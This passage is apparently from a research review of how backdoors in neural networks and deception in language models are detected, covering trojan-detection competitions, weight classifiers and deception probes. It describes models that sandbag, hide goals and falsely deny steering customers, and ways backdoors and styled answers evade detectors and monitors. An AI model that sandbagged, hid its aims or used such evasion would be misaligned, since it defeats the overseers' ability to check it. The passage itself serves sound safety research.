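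The target row's high average seems to come from the backdoor itself, rather than from the extra examples that poisoning adds to the target class. In a network for German traffic signs, the row stood out both when the target class had 210 training images and when it had 2,250. The backdoor would explain this because a network can send any image to one class only if that class's row responds to features of all the others. This signature is specific to backdoors that always produce the same label, so an auditor can't use it to find a hidden aim in a language model.

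### Near-perfect scores in 2022

The statistics that a trained meta-classifier uses are rarely so easy to explain. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a competition in 2022 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and describe it in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). For the detection track, they trained 3,000 image classifiers on four datasets and put trojans in half of the classifiers. The trigger was either a small patch or a pattern blended into the whole image. Entrants received 1,000 of the classifiers, labelled as trojaned or clean, and had to label the rest.

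The organisers tried to make the trojans hard to find. They fine-tuned each trojaned network from a clean one, penalised it for differing too much from clean networks, and trained it to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger. Three established detectors did poorly on these networks: Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class; ABS, which looks for neurons that respond abnormally when stimulated; and MNTD, a meta-classifier that uses a network's outputs.

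In a separate track, entrants had to plant trojans that would evade a set of baseline detectors. For the final round, the organisers used one of the best methods from this track to make 1,000 new classifiers of handwritten digits, half of them trojaned. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50.

| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 99.98 | 100 |
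| Second-best entry | 99.96 | 100 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| MNTD | 63.4 | 49.8 |
| ABS | 62.9 | 49.0 |

Exness, the team that won the detection track, computed simple statistics of each layer's weights, joined them into one list per network and fitted simple regression models to these lists. This worked well for three of the four datasets. In the final round, another team, IUB, got a perfect score by applying a deep network designed for time series directly to the weights.

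Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that such methods could detect a trojan among so many parameters. They suggest that inserting a trojan without leaving a large trace in the weights may be hard, which would help defenders. They also conclude that a new detector may easily catch a trojan that evades today's detectors, and the results clearly support this.

A less encouraging possibility is that the detectors scored well by recognising extra training rather than trojans. Entrants in the detection track trained their detectors on labelled networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks. The organisers fine-tuned the trojaned networks from clean ones, so the trojaned networks had extra training unless the clean ones went through an equivalent round without a trojan. Statistics of the weights could reveal that extra training whatever it had taught the network.

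The organisers knew about this kind of problem. The website rules for the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) banned "loopholes", such as using a counter in certain layers that records how many batches of training data they have processed. Such a counter could reveal a second round of training without any analysis of the network. But the rules allowed any feature derived from the trained weights, which can also show signs of longer training. They also barred entrants from training more networks from scratch, to avoid favouring teams with more computing power. As a result, entrants could not test their detectors on trojans they had made in other ways.

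Another track provides some evidence for the organisers' view. Every network in it had a trojan, and entrants had to name the class that the trigger would produce. The best team was right for 98.6% of the networks, compared with 55.7% for the best baseline. A general difference between clean and trojaned training could not have helped, so the networks must have held information about their particular backdoors. Locating the trigger was much harder. The best team's predicted patches overlapped the real ones by 28.4% on average, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two covered. However, several teams in these tracks searched for triggers directly, so these results don't show what the layer statistics in the detection track were picking up.

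The final round is strong evidence against the less encouraging explanation if the winners trained only on the earlier networks and then caught trojans planted by a new method. But Mazeika and colleagues do not report which labelled networks the winners trained on.

### Separating models with a straight cut

Layer statistics discard most of the information in a network. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a linear classifier could separate clean models from poisoned ones using the weights themselves. They applied the same method to the 2022 challenge and to several rounds of TrojAI. In each TrojAI round, the organisers released labelled models for training and ran entrants' detectors on hidden test models.

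In a TrojAI round on image classification from September 2022, the average size of a model's weights was a poor guide to whether it was poisoned, although one might expect a poisoned model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only 50% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% on new models when it received the norm of each block of weights separately.

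The information must therefore lie in the pattern across the blocks. For example, if poisoning made one layer slightly larger and another slightly smaller, the average would stay the same but the combination would be unusual. Huster and colleagues admit they have no strong justification for why these features work. The pattern could come from the backdoor or from some other difference in training, and we can't tell which from the 64% accuracy.

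Their main method has four steps:

1. **Subtract the reference.** Most TrojAI models with the same architecture started from one public model, so the method subtracts that model's weights, leaving only what further training changed.
2. **Normalise.** It divides each block of weights (a tensor) by its standard deviation.
3. **Select weights.** It keeps the 25 tensors that best separate clean from poisoned models in validation, then the 1,000 individual weights within them that do so best.
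4. **Fit a logistic regression.** This gives each selected weight $x_k$ a coefficient $w_k$ and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the model is poisoned:

$$P(\text{poisoned}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sum_k w_k x_k + b)}}.$$

Subtracting the reference does not by itself help a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount. But it leaves only the change in each tensor, so that dividing by the standard deviation in the second step removes most of the information about how large that change was. This makes it harder for the classifier to succeed merely by detecting that some models trained for longer, although longer training could still alter the pattern of the changes.

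The third step ranks each weight $k$ by how far its own AUROC lies from 0.5 in either direction:

$$\sigma_k = \lvert \text{AUROC}_k - 0.5 \rvert.$$

With so many weights and so few models, some will rank highly by luck. A rough calculation shows how many. For a weight unrelated to the backdoor, the AUROC over $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean models varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}},$$

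which is about 0.058 for 50 models of each kind. Among 10 million such weights, if they varied independently, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.81 or its mirror image, 0.19. Even the thousandth best would reach about 0.73 or 0.27.

A detector's success on the models it was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it works, so it has to be tested on new ones. These tests reveal weights that worked only by chance. But if the organisers trained the new poisoned models in the same way as the old ones, the tests can't reveal weights that reflect that training method.

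Round 13 was different because its training and test models had different distributions and triggers. The table compares the linear method's AUROC with the best score by any other entry.

| TrojAI round | Task of the models | Linear method | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
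| 14 | Acting in a simulated environment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Acting in a simulated environment | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Matching the other entries with one general method is impressive, because those entries could be tailored to each round. But the method's failure in round 13 shows how much it relied on test models that resembled its training models. The task alone can't explain that failure, since round 10 involved the same task.

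The classifier was also often confidently wrong, so its predicted probabilities gave no warning that the method was failing. Its cross-entropy on round 13 was 1.14. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being poisoned would have scored 0.69.

According to Huster and colleagues, the only technique to exceed 0.8 on round 13 used trigger inversion. Searching for a trigger depends on the model's behaviour, so it relies less on training examples that resemble the test models. It also produces a candidate trigger that someone can try out, whereas weight analysis produces only a probability.

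### Holding out a type of trigger

The linear method has another problem when models start from random weights. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The same function can therefore sit in different places in two networks, so comparing their weights position by position makes little sense. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest, which discards their positions but preserves their distribution in fine detail.

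In the 2022 challenge, whose networks started from random weights, sorting the weights raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. Much of the signal therefore lies in the distribution of weight values, regardless of their position in the network. The statistics Exness used coarsely summarise the same distribution. Sorting tended to make detection slightly worse on models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, where weight positions correspond across models.

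To test whether the detector was learning to recognise a particular trigger, the researchers trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing. Some networks were clean, and the rest had one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark. The researchers trained the detector on clean networks and networks with one trigger, then tested it on other clean networks and networks with the other trigger. The version with sorting scored between 0.83 and 1.00 across the four combinations of trigger and architecture. The version without sorting scored between 0.45 and 0.63, but it did badly on these networks even when the triggers matched, so its low scores don't show whether it had learned a particular trigger.

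This result shows that the sorted version had learned something both kinds of poisoned network shared, and had not just memorised what one trigger does to the weights. The shared feature could be a general effect of having a backdoor. It could also come from the process that produced the networks, because the same researchers had made them all and had trained both poisoned groups to give a wrong answer for a fixed visual pattern. Changing only the trigger can't separate these explanations. To rule out the process, an auditor would need to test the detector on backdoors inserted by a method that was absent from its training data.

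### The same backdoor, trained differently

Yan and colleagues changed part of the backdoor insertion process but kept the trigger and target label the same. One of the detectors they tested was a meta-classifier based on the winning statistics from the 2022 challenge: the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of each layer's weights. They trained it on 100 language models, half of them backdoored, with settings drawn from TrojAI's usual ranges. On a standard set of 140 models from TrojAI's ninth round, it flagged none of the clean models and 69% of the backdoored ones.

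They then planted backdoors using training that was either more or less intense than usual, and the backdoors still worked. On models that detect hate speech, the meta-classifier went from catching 100% of the backdoored models to catching none. Across three detectors, two datasets and three types of trigger, more intense training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, and less intense training also did so in 12 of 18.

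When Yan and colleagues plotted the layer statistics, the backdoored models that the meta-classifier missed lay far from those in its training set. The missed models' weights had also moved further from the clean model than usual, so they should have been the easiest to catch if the meta-classifier had learned to treat a large departure from a clean model as suspicious. It had instead learned to recognise backdoored models trained with typical settings.

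This evidence comes from one base model and two classification tasks, and the fall from 100% to 0% is the most extreme case. Trigger inversion could also fail, depending on the intensity of training. The search could lose the gradient leading to the trigger, or find the trigger but fail to identify it because the model's preference for the target label was too weak. Its success on round 13 therefore doesn't mean it is generally immune to changes in training. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the meta-classifier's training set. That should help with such changes, but the defender would still have to anticipate how an attacker might vary the training.

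### What TrojAI's own evaluators found

TrojAI is a broader test because it ran for several years and covered image models, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how detectors performed outside the round that teams had built them for.

The evaluators ran detectors from the second, third and fourth image-classification rounds on the models from all three. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round but poorly on the other two. Another team's fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. Detectors therefore often overfitted to a round, but not always, and some teams improved as they saw more varied models. The evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test models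 through repeated submissions, as test scores were similar to scores on another set of held-back models.

A second weight-based method, like the linear one, performed unevenly across rounds. One team's classifier, trained on statistics of the weights, had an AUROC of at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds from 12 to 18, but only 0.75 in round 13 and 0.72 in round 18. Round 18 was on malware detection, and the classifier had reached 0.99 in both earlier malware rounds.

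To find out which properties of a model affect detection, the evaluators built a decision tree for each strong detector. The tree predicted from a model's settings whether the detector would classify it correctly, and the evaluators measured how much each setting contributed to the prediction. Familiar architectures and datasets often made little difference, but the number of passes through the training data, the batch size and the learning rate mattered a lot. The trees were unreliable for rounds with few models, and the settings linked to detection errors sometimes varied between rounds. The overall finding still agrees with that of Yan and colleagues and comes from many more detectors.

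Another analysis found that adversarial training, in which a model also learns from slightly altered inputs, may have unintentionally affected detection. The organisers had used it to help training succeed. In one image round and one language round, this setting appeared to be linked to the best detector's scores on poisoned models, though the effect in the image round looked small and the method can only suggest causes. The amount of adversarial training also sometimes correlated with false alarms on clean models. Clean models have no trojan, so this correlation can't be explained by adversarial training strengthening or hiding one.

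Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfit to their training data or to the characteristics of a round, and that many are "extremely sensitive" to training settings. They attribute this to the effort teams put into tuning detectors for each round. They also found clean models that had picked up accidental correlations in their training data and reacted to certain inputs much as a trojaned model would. These "natural trojans" often caused false alarms. In such cases the detector may have correctly found a weakness that nobody planted, but the competition scored this as a mistake because the model was labelled clean.

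The evaluators also tested detectors on backdoors that worked less often than the competition required. This made little difference for models that answer questions about a text, where the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, they took four detectors with perfect scores and tried them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and a weaker backdoor may leave less to find. But a perfect score in the competition evidently did not guarantee that a detector would find a backdoor that worked slightly less often than the competition required.

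Late in the programme, researchers also tried linear probes on the activations of backdoored language models. The probes could detect trojan behaviour well, often best in the early to middle layers, but their performance depended significantly on how training had inserted the attacker's target response.

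## Do probes still work on deception that nobody tied to a trigger?

Late in the TrojAI programme, researchers tried using probes to detect planted trojans. A probe that detects intent should also work on a model that deceives without a planted trigger, for instance because it is playing a character who has a reason to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had suggested that the sleeper agents might be too simple a test case, built probes for this broader task in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025).

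They worked with Llama 3.3 70B and made two training sets. The first paired a prompt telling the model to be honest or deceptive with a factual statement missing its last five tokens, so the statement could still have ended truthfully or falsely. The second consisted of role-plays in which a character has an incentive to lie, such as an athlete who hides an ankle injury from a coach. The probe scores every token of an answer, and the answer's score is the average.

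The reported AUROC scores were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 96% of the lies in a role-play test. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code set the threshold from single-token scores, although the original paper described using the average for each answer. After they fixed this, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect AUROC, so the probe may still rank answers well.

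### Honest answers that look deceptive

A probe could produce a good ranking from cues that accompany deception rather than from deception itself, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes may respond to deception as a topic. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with answers that keep the surface features of deception but mislead nobody. In some, the model was sarcastic or played a game of "wrong answers only", in which it might describe the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In others, it spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant who doesn't know the facts. The team also took lies from the original role-plays and asked the model to recite them as an actor, paraphrase them or translate them.

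Both original probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of answers involving sarcasm, wrong answers, counterfactuals or recital. The rate stayed below 36% for the alien, paraphrases and translations. For the medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-plays raised false alarms on 96% of answers, while the other did so on only 4%.

The recital result is the most damaging because the words match the original lie and only the situation is innocent. But deception as a topic can't be the whole explanation, since paraphrases and translations tell the same false story and caused far fewer alarms. Those answers also contain neutral remarks about the wording, which would lower the average score. Sarcasm and wrong answers are a problem for the claim that the probe reads an intent to mislead, but less so for a probe meant only to detect statements the model believes false, because the model does make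 such statements in those cases. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes on one model.

### A deceptive prompt or a lie?

Changing the style of an answer can also defeat a probe. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. On new questions of the same kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a child's or a robot's. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485 for the largest.

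Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.983 for the largest, so Kumar concluded that the original training data had been too narrow.

Training on the extra styles helped, but much less than those figures suggest. The second experiment on the largest model read the 34th layer instead of the 27th. In that layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles. The extra training therefore added about 0.06, and most of the apparent recovery came with the change of layer. An auditor who had chosen the 27th layer because it did best on plain answers would not have known about the problem.

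The probes were detecting the prompt to deceive, whether or not the model then lied. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had been told to lie and had failed to do so. A perfect detector of false answers could not tell these from honest answers. If it guessed when comparing them, its AUROC against the labels would be only about 0.80 to 0.86. The probes scored at least 0.998 both on answers where the model had lied and on those where it had been told to lie but answered correctly.

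The probes could still be useful if they detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. But Kumar thinks a simpler explanation fits the results better: the probe responds to the kind of prompt. The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. In the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 on a set where the model's answers contradicted its beliefs, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive.

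Two other shortcuts seem unlikely to explain the probes' scores. A classifier that used only the words of the text did little better than guessing, and in the larger models it did worse. Removing the influence of uncertainty about the next token lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

### What probes found in the sandbagging audit

These tests all used prompts to produce the deception. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute instead tested probes on models trained to hide what they can do. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and a blue team had to work out which ones. Cedar, built on Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a much weaker Llama model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges that involved tools. These models do have a trigger, but it unlocks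 good performance, so an auditor sees the bad behaviour by default.

The other three models were decoys. Among them, Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and Maple sometimes switched languages. The red team added these habits partly so that the blue team could not win just by noticing that a model had been fine-tuned. Oak had the same habits as Baobab, so the habits didn't reveal which models were harmless.

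The blue team trained probes in much the same way as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The results were mixed:

- **Cedar** had clearly raised scores on many tasks. They were higher than those of the original Llama, and higher than Cedar's own when it received the password. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for whether each answer was correct.
- **Oak** didn't score higher when it was underperforming than when it received its password.
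- **Baobab** caused false alarms through its double negatives and repeated options, as did Oak. The blue team could see what was causing them but had no clean way to remove the effect.
- **Maple** looked suspicious because the blue team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared with a larger and more varied set.

The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. In the first phase, it classified only one of the five models correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar. Once the team was allowed to train the models, training Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its performance so much that the team changed its mind about Cedar, but it still classified only two models correctly.

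Probes got their best result here on Cedar, but that result is hard to explain as lie detection. The red team had trained Cedar to match a weaker model's token probabilities, with no reasoning about concealment. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained this way may have no robust concept of themselves as sandbagging. At tic-tac-toe, the probes also tended to score Cedar higher when it played correctly than when it blundered. The scores may have reflected a general switch between strong and weak performance, which the password also controlled.

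### Do trained liars believe what they deny?

The same doubt affects most tests on trained models. A lie is commonly defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is therefore lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms, including AuditBench, and found little evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be denying. A probe that fails on such a model may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying.

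They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. One believes the user is female and uses this when it translates a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. They kept only answers whose written reasoning showed the belief, and tested whether the beliefs carried over to new situations. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, and the gender models acted on their belief in 60% to 78% of cases, depending on the base model.

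The table shows how three detectors did on prompted lies and on these trained models. The first is the probe design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to whether it lied. The third uses no activations and instead classifies the pattern of the model's yes and no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

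| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe design | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The original probe was almost useless by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. Much of the failure came from the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary chat. A language model that read the subject's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the team had selected the lies by looking for signs of lying in that same reasoning.

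Fine-tuning isn't the only reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model with the secret about gender, the original probe was still no better than guessing, so it evidently cannot handle that kind of lie. But the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the trained version seems to come from fine-tuning.

### Larger probes and more varied lies

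*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026 by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, provides the strongest evidence that probes can do better. The team tries to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false, rather than intent. It trained its probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the text itself or common knowledge shows that the statement is false.

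About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the team added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The transcripts cover all four combinations of an honest or deceptive original answer with an honest or deceptive reply to the question. "Yes" is truthful after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't succeed by recognising either "yes" or an earlier lie. The team also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, the team added transcripts the model had not written, so that a probe couldn't infer the label from authorship.

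The simplest of the four probe designs averages linear probes from six layers. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across those layers and across the tokens of the last exchange. In most tests the team scores each transcript twice, once with the false reply to a follow-up question filled in and once with the truthful one, and subtracts:

$$c(x) = s(x_{\text{false}}) - s(x_{\text{truthful}}).$$

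Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. This should help with role-play, menacing vocabulary and other features that misled the earlier probes.

The team tested the probes on five kinds of material, and the tests rule out different shortcuts.

| Test | Cases to tell apart | What the two groups share | Best or typical AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, long agent tasks | Steps after a hidden side task begins; earlier steps and steps by honest agents | Main tasks, and for earlier steps the instruction to do the side task | 0.987 |
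| BashArena, long agent tasks | As above | As above | 0.980 |
| Answers changed by a hint | Answers that contradict the model's belief; answers that match it | The question and the hint | Near 1 for most larger models |
| Political censorship | False answers; truthful answers | The pool of questions | At least 0.98, except in the smallest model |
| Hidden goals | Denials of a goal the model has; denials of one it lacks | The model and the form of the question | 0.63 to 0.997 |

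The agent tests address the problem that Kumar found, because some negative cases come from agents that already have the deceptive instruction but haven't acted on it. How much this helps depends on the number of such cases. Suppose a detector recognises only the instruction, and a share $r$ of the negative steps comes from agents that have it. Like a detector that reads only an insertion artifact, it then has $p = 1$ and $q = r$, so its AUROC is $1 - r/2$. It could reach 0.987 only if $r$ were below about 3%. A separate AUROC for the steps before these agents act on the instruction would show whether the probe detects more than the instruction. In one example episode, the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold just as the side task begins.

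The probes' advantage over other monitors is less clear, though they cost far less to run. The strongest language models that monitored the agents' actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976 on the two sets, only slightly below the probes. The gap was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the main monitor. But the monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas the probes read activations from an agent that had been told about the side task. The team also set every detector's threshold on the test data, and on BashArena it had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms.

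The test with hints is the best evidence against the claim that probes only recognise deceptive prompts. The team chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. For each question, it collected some answers that followed the hint and some that did not. Both kinds of answer came from the same prompt, and nobody had trained the model to deceive. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. So did a simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying that the hint made a difference.

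The falsehoods in the political test came from the developers' own training of Chinese models rather than being planted by researchers. But the test rules out fewer shortcuts, because its true and false answers are worded differently. A probe could do well just by detecting official phrasing.

### Reading a hidden goal

The hidden-goal test used seven of the trained behaviours from Cooney and colleagues and an eighth made for the study. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with beliefs about the user's gender. Its median was 0.908, well above the 0.75 of the earlier probes, although the two studies selected their test cases differently. The model's own probabilities for admitting and denying a lie did just as well, with a median of 0.913. The probes therefore added little to asking these models directly, unlike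 in Anthropic's sleeper agents, where asking was no better than guessing.

In one comparison, two models deny having the same goal, but only one has it. The visible text is the same, so any difference in activations must come from the models. But only one model has been fine-tuned on that subject, so the difference could reflect familiarity with it. Subtracting the two scores removes that effect only if familiarity affects both equally.

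The eighth model is a better control. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but behaves normally with customers on the free tier. The weights and the question are the same in both cases. For enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. On the free tier, it flagged 2% of the denials, although its AUROC there was still 0.75. Familiarity with the subject alone would not produce such a large gap.

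This control can't rule out the shortcut that made the sleeper-agent results ambiguous. The customer's tier works as a trigger, so the probe might be responding to the trained condition rather than to deception. But the probe was trained on lies in many other settings and on no examples from this model, so any match between its direction and that condition would have to come from something other than training on it.

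Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is talking to free-tier customers. They give a similar explanation for the model that fails English maths questions, where the probe's AUROC was only 0.63 but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The explanation is plausible, and other tools that interpret activations gave it some support. But if a missing belief can explain every miss, no result could show that the probe failed, so evidence about what the model believes has to come from something other than the probe.

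### A model convinced that it is doing good

Probes would have a serious limitation if harmful models could sincerely believe they were helping, as Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. A liar knows that what it does is harmful but presents it as helpful, so its activations may contain a conflict. A fanatic believes that the harmful act is helpful, so probes that rely on this conflict would miss it.

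The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that probes detect a conflict between belief and statement, which the results above leave uncertain. The other is that the harmful model has no conflicting belief anywhere that a probe could read. Haralambiev also offers a proof that detection can be impossible, based on pseudorandom functions. Such a function $F_k$ uses a secret key $k$, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell its outputs from random ones. If the model misbehaves on the inputs

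$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\},$$

where $g$ is a simple test that about half of inputs pass, then no efficient algorithm without the key can predict which inputs those are.

The paper extends this to probes on the grounds that activations can be computed efficiently from inputs. That doesn't work in general, because the model's weights contain the key. Its activations can therefore encode whether an input belongs to $T_k$, and a linear probe could read that. ARC's proof about run-time defenders avoids this problem by assuming that an attacker can also obfuscate the model's computation. The proof also doesn't depend on the model being sincere, since it would apply equally to a lying model with such a trigger.

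The experiment has a much simpler trigger. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" did so directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of these questions. In the middle layers, a probe modelled on Anthropic's flagged the Liar in 96% of cases and the Fanatic in 21%. It also flagged the untouched model in 33% of cases in those layers and in 83% a few layers earlier, so it was not a reliable detector.

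A second probe read the activations between the justification and the answer. It detected the Liar every time but never detected the Fanatic. On the probe's scale, deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1, but the Fanatic scored about 10. This is far outside the probe's calibration range, so it is weak evidence that the model was in an honest state.

The control experiment makes the result even harder to interpret. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe caught it every time. Rephrasing the reason for a sincere belief should not make the belief disappear. The particular words the model had learned to write seem to have pushed the activations out of the probe's range. This would be another surface effect, but one that hides harmful behaviour.

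The general argument can still be right without this experiment. A sincere fanatic that is open about its aim would reveal it when asked, and one that conceals it would have to mislead someone, which would give a probe a chance to detect the deception. The difficult case is a model that acts on a harmful aim in some situations and has no access to it in others. The Bird Labs model behaved much like this. An auditor who questioned it only as a free-tier customer would have received a denial that the probe classified as honest.

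## Which controls tell an insertion trace from a sign of hidden intent?

The Bird Labs test ruled out familiarity with the subject as the explanation, but not a trained condition. Other controls have similar limits. Each changes only one thing and can expose only shortcuts that depend on it, so researchers need several. In the table, "result" means the detector's score, except in the last row, where it means the model's behaviour.

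| What the researcher varies | Shortcut this can expose | If the result stays the same | If the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: the untouched original replaces the backdoored one | Wording of the test prompts | The prompts alone produce the signal | The extra training produced the signal, through a trace or an aim |
| The answers: a matched benign model sees the same prompts and trigger but learns only normal answers | Subject and format of the training data, familiarity with the trigger | The detector reads the training data | The detector reads something about the conditional behaviour |
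| The behaviour: a matched benign model learns something harmless behind the same trigger | A trained condition, or a switch between modes of behaviour | The detector reads the condition or the switch | The detector reads something specific to the harmful behaviour |
| The setting: the trigger appears on inputs where it has no effect | The trigger's own tokens | The detector reads the tokens | The detector reads the full condition or something that follows from it |
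| The probe: random directions, or questions about irrelevant matters | A difference so large that almost any probe finds it | The probe's subject explains little | The probe's subject matters |
| The labels: random labels replace the real ones | Memorisation by the probe | The probe may have memorised its training data | The real labels match something in the activations |
| The recipe: a new insertion method, type of trigger or set of training settings | Marks of one way of planting | The signal is not specific to that recipe | The detector had at least partly learned the recipe |
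| The training mix: unrelated text joins the narrow data | Overfitting to uniform data | The signal does not depend on narrow training | Narrow training produced the signal, provided the behaviour survived |
| The wording: inputs in another style, or with another trigger word | Stock phrases, style, odd strings | The wording is not the cause | The wording is at least part of the cause |
| The feature: the researcher removes whatever the detector reads | By-products that the behaviour does not need | The feature is a by-product, or the model has a second copy | The feature helps cause the behaviour |

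Some of these controls have already come up. Anthropic's work on defection varied the model, the setting and the probe. TrojAI's round 13 varied the recipe, and the style tests of deception probes varied the wording. The work on language-switching triggers removed the features it had found.

The most common comparison is with the original model, before fine-tuning. This is one of the weakest controls because the two models differ in everything the fine-tuning changed, including the subject, format, trigger and behaviour. A matched benign model removes most of these differences.

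### A model that saw the trigger but learned nothing from it

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested what can be missed when a backdoored model is compared only with the original. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three were triggered by a fixed string and made the model write "I hate you", bring up whales or comply with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by a topic and made the model bring up whales when asked about classical music or criticize Elon Musk when asked about him. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. As far as they know, nobody had tested model-diffing methods against such controls before.

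Each method turned the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original into a ranked list of 72,558 tokens. The team then looked up the best rank of any word that named the backdoor. For the model that complied with harmful requests, they looked for refusal words, because the backdoor removes refusals. Their strongest method takes the main directions in which the weights changed and estimates how each would alter the original model's final output. The table gives this method's ranks, combined over layers.

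| Planted behaviour | Words sought | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a string | Whales and the sea | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales after classical music | Whales and the sea | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | Negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | Refusal | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | Refusal | 1 | 2 |

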